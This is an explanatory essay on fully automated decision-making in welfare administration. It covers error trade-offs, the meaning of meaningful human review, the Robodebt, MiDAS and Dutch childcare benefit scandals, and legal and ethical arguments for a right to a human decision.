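# Fully automated decision-making without human control: the legal and ethical case for keeping humans in the loop

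## Automated decisions, predictions and human review: the basic terms

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces or largely determines, such as the refusal of a benefit, the suspension of a delivery driver's account or the size of a loan. The software may only apply rules that officials wrote, or it may be a predictive system, which estimates something unknown about a person from patterns in past records. Lawyers distinguish solely automated decisions, in which no person has a real part before the decision takes effect. The *Data protection and privacy* part of a 2025 Act of the British Parliament treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

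Welfare agencies are now buying such software. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that American states face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors in SNAP, the food-aid programme, and are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is trialling a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. Its spokesperson promised in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that a member of staff would always decide the selected cases. Officials in Amsterdam and Nevada have given similar assurances about their systems. These assurances leave open the two central questions of when a person must decide and what makes that person's involvement meaningful.

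### One claim, from application to outcome

In a hypothetical city, a woman named Rosa Keller has lost some of her working hours and applies for help with the rent. The city receives 10,000 such claims a year, more than it can investigate, so it has built a predictive system to pick out the ones that deserve a closer look. Other people have settled much of what will happen to her form before it arrives.

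The developers first chose what to predict. The city wants to pay the right amount to people who qualify, but a computer can predict that only after someone turns it into an entry in a dataset. This entry is the label, the recorded outcome that developers train the system to predict, and it is often a stand-in for what the system's users care about. Here the developers chose "an investigator found an error" as the label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats this choice as part of problem formulation, along with the choice of inputs and of the population to which the predictions apply. A caseworker involved in the choice could have objected that investigators record both a forged payslip and a misread question as errors.

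Developers of predictive systems tend to use whatever data are easily available. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of police forces that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest. The textbook's *Introduction* explains that bias in the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict, is certain to bias the predictions, whereas bias in another column of the data does not necessarily do so.

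Next the developers selected past records. Only claims that staff had once investigated carried the label, and staff had not picked those claims at random. Amsterdam had the same problem with Smart Check, a model for sorting welfare applications. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model's code and test results. Its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff using the older manual process flagged only around 7 per cent of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Someone who knew how the investigators had worked could have raised both problems at this stage.

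During training, a program searches the records for combinations of details that tended to go with the label and stores what it finds as numerical weights, which make up the model. Smart Check used 15 such details, drawn from housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None of them was an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies for these. An analyst can step in at this point to test the model on claims not used in training.

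Keller now applies, and the model uses her details to calculate a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. People call this score a prediction, but it need not be about the future, because her form either already contains an error or does not. The score reflects how often investigators found errors in similar past claims. A clerk could still correct a mistyped income before the claim is scored, but the model will not receive any fact that the form has no box for.

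The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the level above which the city flags a claim or decides it against the claimant. Amsterdam used 0.56. Keller's city uses 0.60, which its managers chose with their number of investigators in mind. The managers also chose what happens above the threshold, and the same score could have led to a phone call or a refusal. In their city, a flag stops the payment until an investigator has finished. In Amsterdam, a flag did not mean rejection either, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. A system that "only selects cases" can therefore harm people before anyone decides their claims.

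In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing between the prediction, the final decision and the outcome, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. They cite a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

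People are involved all along this line, so almost any system can be said to involve some. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, applies the phrase "human in the loop" both to workers who clean training data and to doctors who use an AI system's first reading of an X-ray. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, does not count people who design a system or only enter the data as meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO looks for someone who can still change the outcome for this claimant before it applies to her. It is more helpful to use "human in the loop" in the narrower sense, for a person who must act before the software's output takes effect.

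### False flags and missed cases

If Keller's claim is correct, her flag is a false flag, because the system marked a problem where there is none. The opposite mistake is a missed case, where the system lets through a claim that contains an error. A year of claims in her city might come out as follows.

| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (0.60 or above) | 400 | 500 (false flags) | 900 |
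| Not flagged | 200 (missed cases) | 8,900 | 9,100 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Engineers call this kind of table a confusion matrix. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the standard names for the two mistakes, false positive and false negative.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the thing sought is rare. The system sorts 9,300 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would sort 9,400 correctly. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. At 0.80, the city might flag 350 claims, only 100 of them wrongly, but it would miss 350 errors instead of 200. Which threshold is better depends on what a month without rent money does to a household and what an overpayment costs the city, and a statistician has no special authority on either.

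A system can also miss many cases while raising many alerts. Liu and colleagues report an outside test of a widely used hospital warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients in hospital.

The phrase "rate of false flags" is ambiguous. In Keller's city, 56 per cent of flagged claims are false flags, yet only 5 per cent of correct claims are flagged. Both percentages count the same 500 wrongly flagged people, first as a share of all flagged claims and then as a share of all correct claims. In Amsterdam, the choice of denominator changed which group appeared worse off. In the city's original model, 40 per cent of flags on Dutch applicants were false, against 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so a flag was less reliable for the Dutch. But among applicants with nothing to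 investigate, the model flagged 26 per cent of Dutch applicants and 44 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. The city chose a third measure, false flags as a share of everyone in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which claims contain errors. In practice, the "truth" in the table is usually another official's judgement. Nobody may ever check the unflagged claims, so missed cases are much harder to count than false flags.

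### Fixed rules, learned models and drafted rulings

The software that handled Keller's claim used a model learned from data. It could as easily have used a fixed rule, such as refusing any claim where savings exceed a set sum. Officials choose such a rule in advance, and the software applies it the same way every time. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. When the till rejects a card, it is applying a decision that a person has already made.

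Fixed rules bring consistency, but programmers may mistranslate a policy into code or invent one where the text is vague. Rules also can't account for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for allocating home care that asked about foot problems. An assessor correctly entered that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. Any person reading the file would have seen that the answer was misleading.

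Nobody writes the rule that a learned model follows. The same chapter distinguishes models that copy past human decisions, such as software trained to give essays the marks that teachers gave, from models that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. A model that copies teachers can inherit their prejudices and still give marks for reasons no teacher would accept, such as the use of long words. A model that predicts an outcome avoids these problems only if the outcome exists independently of anyone's opinion. Smart Check was closer to the essay marker than to the loan model because its label was the judgement of earlier staff, even though it looked like a prediction.

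Language models, a newer technology, are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to what they receive. An agency can give one a whole case file and ask it to draft a decision. Nevada's employment department is introducing such a tool, run by Google, for appeals over unemployment benefit. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling, which the referee handling the appeal must sign. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from every document. The department's director says both faults are now fixed. The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. This target does not distinguish wrongful refusals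 from wrongful awards.

A draft ruling shows no score or threshold that a reviewer could question. Its mistakes appear in finished prose, and omissions are the hardest to notice because a referee who reads only the draft cannot see what the tool left out. The risk extends beyond Nevada. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help caseworkers trace themes through a family's file but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases.

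### Four positions for a person

Writers on these systems describe the human as "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to the remote control of machines, where an operator joined a real circuit of sensors and motors, and objects that readers learn little from the phrase about what the person does in a decision system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a better test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process stops, and at most a switch if it continues, since they may be able to redirect it but it can run without them.

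In Keller's city, a caseworker might decide with advice, meaning that she reads the file, talks to Keller and treats the score as one item among several. Amsterdam described its own arrangement this way. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, states that one employee checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, another investigates it and a third makes the final decision.

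Or the caseworker might approve each output, saying yes or no to a finished proposal. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, because each decision still needs her agreement, but the first can easily turn into the second without anyone noticing. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) describes referees who keep full authority and use the tool as support, but the signing of a drafted ruling, as The Nevada Independent describes it, looks more like approval. Pressure to save time makes this shift more likely. The tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, and human review can add between 10 and 30 more, while some appeals took only 10 minutes under the old process. One state senator has asked where the saving is if the review is done properly. The easiest way to save time is to review less, and *Data Governance for Generative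 and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of every decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, has the same effect even when the volume is low.

When a supervisor monitors many outputs, the city's letters go out without her approval while she watches a screen and intervenes if something looks wrong. Giving her a short period to veto a refusal does not change this, as Baum and Laux point out, because the refusal takes effect if she does nothing. If she reads the logs a week later, she can improve next month's decisions, but it is too late to change Keller's.

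The remaining option is for a person to review decisions only on appeal. A wrong decision is then corrected only if Keller realises it is wrong and finds the energy to contest it. Appeals also mostly reveal mistakes that leave claimants with too little, since few will complain of having received too much. Reviewing only flagged claims has a similar limitation, because a caseworker who sees the 900 flagged claims does not see the 200 missed cases. Amsterdam allowed for this by letting staff send unflagged applications for investigation.

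A person in any of these positions may still fail to check a decision well. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" without real judgement does not oversee anything, and that a well-prepared supervisor outside the chain may protect people better. Meaningful human review needs a person with the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome. For Keller, that means a caseworker who knows what the model leaves out, has her payslips and an hour to read them, and can release the rent money without anyone's permission.

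## Three benefit systems in which errors went unchecked

During the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money from large numbers of people who owed nothing, or far less than the agencies claimed. In Australia and Michigan, software could generate a finding of debt or fraud without an official looking at the case. Dutch officials handled files, but they could not see the reasons for the risk scores they worked from.

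### Robodebt: an average used as proof

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The software used fixed rules rather than a predictive system, and applied them to the wages employers had reported to the tax office and the income people had declared to Centrelink, the government's benefits service.

Australian law assesses income by the fortnight, so a person with irregular work may qualify for a different amount each time. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Justice Murphy (2021) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* how the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights, a method the parties called income averaging.

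Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly declares no wages.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Year's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged wages | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | – | A$1,000 | A$13,000 |

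Averaging moves half of her wages into months when she had none. The yearly total is still correct, so nobody would find the mistake by checking it against the tax records. Averaging also understates what she earned while working, but this does not help her, because she claimed nothing then. Under a simplified rule, she receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut her payment by A$450, and over 13 fortnights the department would ask her to repay A$5,850. The method is accurate only for people whose earnings never change, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent jobs.

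The department had compared the same records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file. Staff manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Officers examined the file and could ask employers for information, according to Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Robodebt shifted this work to the person suspected of having been overpaid.

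The software sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income by a deadline. If she sent nothing, or too little, it treated the averaged figures as correct, calculated a debt and issued a demand. The department could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. No official acted as a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, at any point in this process, so only the person who received the letter could stop it.

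Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, writes that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. That is an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

Several people noticed the problem long before the scheme ended. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. By the end of May 2017, members of the administrative appeals tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone.

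An outside check also failed when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

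The scheme ended only after people challenged it in court. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law, and in November the government conceded a test case brought by a woman named Amato. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission also named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm.

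### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but with a more serious accusation, fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud from late 2013 to mid-2015.

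Michigan charged quadruple penalties, the highest in the United States, so many of the accused faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars. Government Technology reports that the agency collected by taking part of people's wages and seizing their income tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions in two groups. The first group contained more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The state's review found that 93 per cent of the findings it checked were wrong, a figure that the Associated Press (2017) also links to determinations made by the computer. The second group contained roughly 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified the suspected fraud but staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454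 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

The figures can't establish that staff halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have handled clearer cases, or ones where the claimant had replied. The second figure is still alarming, because agency staff took part in each of those decisions and almost half failed when a colleague reviewed them.

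Averaging was again the main cause of error. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged quarterly wage information. A quarter has 13 weeks, so a worker who earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned US$500 in every week, including the eight spent on benefit. Even a correct figure would not have proved fraud, since people also misreport their earnings by accident.

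Claimants had trouble contesting the findings because they often did not know what they had supposedly done. In April 2016 the state's auditor general called on the agency to explain its accusations better. The agency had stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings alone in August 2015, but Government Technology describes records suggesting that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, helped expose the false accusations, and the next governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan.

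### The Dutch affair: officials with a score and no reasons

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a predictive system to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. This formally kept a human in the loop, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The model also used lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

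An official who isn't told the reason for a score can't check it against the file. If she knew the reason was a sudden rise in childcare hours, she could ask whether the parent had started a new job. Without the reason, she knows only that the parent is under suspicion, and she may read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as confirmation.

Apart from the score, fraud teams also investigated childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used them, with little inquiry into each family. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not account for the last €500 of her own contribution might have to repay the entire €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when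 it ruled that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion. Joop's opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* describes objecting as almost pointless during those years.

In one mother's case, the tax authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it rightly, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. It also deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare benefits. In 2017 it began taking money from her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718. She told the court that she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute this.

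Lawyers, the national ombudsman and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL brought the affair to light between 2017 and 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament for passing severe legislation and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

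### What a competent reviewer could have caught

An experienced caseworker would have spotted many of these errors quickly. In the Robodebt example, one payslip or a call to the employer would have shown that the woman's job had ended halfway through the year. A Michigan investigator could have asked in which weeks a claimant had earned the money and whether a mistake on the form was deliberate.

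Such checks take time, which the Australian government was trying to save. At the earlier rate of about 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to review the files of the 433,000 people against whom the government raised unlawful debts. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that scheme. Properly reviewing each case would have caught most of the false debts, but it would also have made the scheme far smaller and the forecast savings impossible.

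Some of the people who received letters had been overpaid. About 202,000 members of the class action got no money from the 2021 settlement, largely because the government had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other evidence they supplied. The tax data were therefore a reasonable basis for asking questions, but it was illegal to treat the average as proof of what someone had earned. Murphy declared debts invalid where officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person earned a steady income.

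Robodebt also shows the limits of human review. A reviewer instructed to accept an average as sufficient proof will approve the same invalid debt as an automated system, but more slowly. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a "Manual Compliance Intervention" programme as the first version of Robodebt, so staff had some part in the scheme at the start. The tribunal members who rejected averaging had the knowledge, evidence and authority to change the debt in front of them, but they could not stop the department from sending more letters.

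A careful investigator in Michigan could have prevented a false finding but could not have reduced the penalty when a finding was correct. Not all of the hardship in the system came from the software. Bridge Michigan notes that the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40 per cent to 27 per cent by 2019, but the state had tightened its eligibility laws two years before it introduced MiDAS.

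The Dutch rules show most clearly the limits of human review as a remedy. Officials who knew the reasons behind a score could have dismissed more groundless suspicions. But under the all-or-nothing rule, an official who correctly found €500 missing would still have triggered a demand for €10,000, so better detection of small errors would have ruined more families. Only legislators, or judges willing to read the law differently, could fix that rule.

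### Compensation and reform by the end of 2026

Australia has spent longer repairing the damage than it spent running the scheme. It cancelled the averaged debts and began refunds in 2020, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. At that time, Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he leaned towards a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The royal commission later uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known or had not cared. Those documents led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, with up to A$475 million in further compensation. It includes a claim for misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless abuse of official power, but the parties settled before that claim went to trial.

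Under this settlement, people the government took money from can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can also claim. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. About 125,000 people have registered. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

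The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year. The agency kept MiDAS but now requires a person to verify fraud findings.

The Dutch government chose to assess every parent who came forward. By early 2026, about 69,000 people had applied and it had recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each of whom receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Those figures are a poor measure of how many people the affair harmed. People who had worked closely on the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal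 warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry is not asking for the money back, but the mistake delayed help for real victims.

Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation, but individual assessment of these claims has nearly broken down. In March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee that calculates actual losses. The queue would have taken another 15 years to clear, so the government asked them to switch to faster routes based on standard amounts (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). By September the foundation that runs one of those routes was completing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to complete 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel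 dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

The courts are still widening the state's responsibility. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of the mother who had more than €200,000 in benefits reclaimed or withheld. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children will have to prove that the state was careless towards them too. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) raised the ruling with the responsible minister eight days later.

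Reform of automated decision-making itself has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published rules that outside experts could examine. It also proposed a body with power to audit automated decisions. The government promised to consider both, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed on either recommendation. It also described newer government assessment systems in which someone who wins a review gets only another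 assessment, after which the software decides again.

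## Reasons for requiring a human decision, and the objections

The scandals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands are stronger evidence against bad software than for requiring human decisions, since better software might have avoided the same errors. Anyone who wants to require a human decision even where the software works well needs another reason.

Some lawyers now discuss this requirement as a possible human right. Shany (2023) found that campaigners and lawmakers justify new rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The moral claims matter most here, because an analysis of the problem could also lead to a call for better programs. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the requirement to mean that a person must exercise judgement after the software has classified an individual, since people already help to design every system.

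### Facts the model does not have

Rosa Keller's score of 0.71 might have had an innocent cause. Suppose her employer paid three months of overdue wages at once, so her income appeared to jump just before she asked for help with the rent. Investigators have often found errors in claims with such jumps, and the form has no box for explaining them. A caseworker could learn the reason in a two-minute phone call.

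One argument for requiring a human decision is based on individual circumstances. A predictive system uses a fixed set of inputs, and for some people a fact outside those inputs ought to change the outcome. Nobody knows in advance who these people are. It is careless to impose a serious harm on someone without checking for such a fact, so a person who can take in new facts should look at the case first.

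Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, defend the main premises. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a given individual, however accurate it is on average, and should take more care when the risk of harm is greater. Exceptions can arise because the training data contain too few people like the individual, because the model is too simple, or because an agency uses it on a different population. In Keller's case, nobody recorded the relevant fact. American law already protects some exceptions. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because they prevented courts from considering the offender's character or the circumstances of the crime.

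Collecting more data reduces uncertainty only up to a point. A medical model that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer matches as it considers more details about each one. Some uncertainty also remains however much data is collected, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life to prevent a murder. Even a model with every available fact about the newborn could not justify confining the child.

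The proposed right would also protect people who cannot show that the software was wrong. A defendant jailed until trial can never prove that he would have appeared in court, but he can still show that the judge did not consider whether the prediction fit his case.

Huq would rather repair the model. If the model lacks a relevant fact, correcting one case at a time leaves the flaw in place for everyone who does not complain, and may delay a proper repair. The law also often specifies in advance which facts are relevant. If a rule excludes anyone with savings above a set sum, for example, a human reviewer cannot make an exception for an applicant's bad luck.

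Repairing an automated system and reviewing its individual decisions can complement each other. A caseworker who hears about overdue wages from a dozen claimants learns that the form should ask about them, and Huq accepts that individual cases can help to diagnose faults. But developers can't add a question for every one-off event. Even a fixed rule about savings depends on facts that may be recorded incorrectly, such as whether the money in a joint account belongs to the claimant.

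The argument has nevertheless become weaker since 2022, when Cen and Raghavan wrote that most data-driven rules could not use features missing from their training data. A language model can now read Keller's letter about her wages and request the payslip. Uncertainty about future events will remain, but caseworkers face it too, so it is a reason to limit the harm a decision can do, whether a person or a machine makes it.

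### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from the American constitutional guarantee of due process. When the state takes away someone's benefits, it must explain why and let her respond before an impartial official. Automated systems tend to leave her without the reasons she needs to respond and to make officials assume that the computer is right, which makes a hearing of little use. Citron concludes that agencies must build explanations into these systems, train hearing officers to resist automation bias and keep some decisions out of software entirely.

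Colorado's benefit system shows why explanations matter. It prompted caseworkers to record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy required the question. The system kept no log of the facts and rules behind each step. A homeless person who lost food stamps therefore could not tell whether a caseworker had entered a false fact or a programmer had invented a rule. Citron proposes an audit trail that records every fact and rule that contributed to the outcome. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

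Finding faults in code is expensive, and American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its likely benefit under a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron argues that judges who consider only one claimant will get this calculation wrong. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find a programming error that cost one family $4,000. The fee far exceeds that family's loss, but if the same error would have affected 5,000 families, the fee works out to $10 per family, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to run again.

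Citron would not automate decisions that the law leaves open, where an official "may" act or where people can plead circumstances that no programmer could anticipate. Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion.

Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court can decline to hear an appeal without explanation, and trial judges reject objections without explanation too. Designers supply reasons in advance when they choose a system's data and purpose, and those reasons may be harder to manipulate later than a judge's. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, compares software to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for storing its products too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain exactly how it works.

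The comparison doesn't hold for a system like the one that scored Keller. A food company can check the reading with its own thermometer, and it knows that it has to lower the temperature. Keller has no way to check her score of 0.71, and she can't tell from it what to dispute. The score also reflects how often investigators objected to claims like hers, which is a much less reliable measure than temperature. A general account of the system might justify the city's decision to buy it, but she still wouldn't know why her rent money had stopped.

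Language models can now write a page of fluent reasons in seconds, but those reasons may have little to do with how the outcome was reached. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan under which a referee who disagrees with the drafted ruling must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Signing the draft is easier, but a referee who signs for that reason gives the claimant a human decision in form only, with reasons that no person has thought through.

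Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies should adopt new tools only where these strengthen the foundations of an agency's legitimacy. An accurate audit trail could do that even if no human wrote it. Citron's argument therefore supports giving people the true reasons for a decision and a hearing before someone who can reverse it, but it does not rule out automating many first decisions.

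### Correct decisions that may still wrong someone

Suppose instead that the software is right and Keller's form does contain an error. Some critics would say that the city still wronged her by acting on a statistical profile. They would argue that each person deserves respect as an individual, who may act differently from others, and that basing a serious decision about her on what other people did fails to respect her, even if the decision is correct.

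Cen and Raghavan give the example of a college that uses earlier students' results to predict how well applicants would do. Such a college holds each applicant responsible for the performance of strangers. In their view, respect for an applicant's dignity does not entitle her to a place, but it does require real deliberation about her own circumstances when a decision could do serious harm.

But people also generalise. A caseworker who distrusts sudden jumps in income learned to do so from other claimants, and seat-belt laws are based on figures about drivers in general. Huq also doubts that the word "dignity" settles much, since a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five different uses of it. Dignity might even be a reason to prefer machines, because a welfare applicant may find it humiliating to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who may dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot,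 a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

These points do not refute a narrower version of the argument. Huq discusses a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour, whereas the owner would have made the same bet.

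This difference matters a great deal for an accusation but hardly at all for a forecast. If nine in ten claimants with a certain wage pattern had committed fraud, an agency that relied on the pattern alone would also accuse the honest tenth. Huq treats this mainly as a problem for the state's interest in deterrence, since people have less reason to behave well if their behaviour doesn't affect the verdict.

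The honest claimant has her own complaint, however, because nothing she did could have protected her. She objects to the evidence, whether a person or a program relied on it. An investigator who reasons that "people like this usually cheat" wrongs her in the same way, but a program that compares her payslips with her form does not.

The remaining reason is the wish to be heard by another human being. Huq suspects that this wish may be a habit of the present, and that later generations will find machine decisions ordinary. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a simple comparison of human and machine flaws leaves out. Even if they are right, a conversation with an official who did not make the first decision might satisfy much of the wish.

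### Someone to answer for the outcome

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name. We can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if she could foresee and control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do, because its behaviour depends on the data it learns from as well as on their instructions. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. One way to close the gap would be to have a person make or approve each decision.

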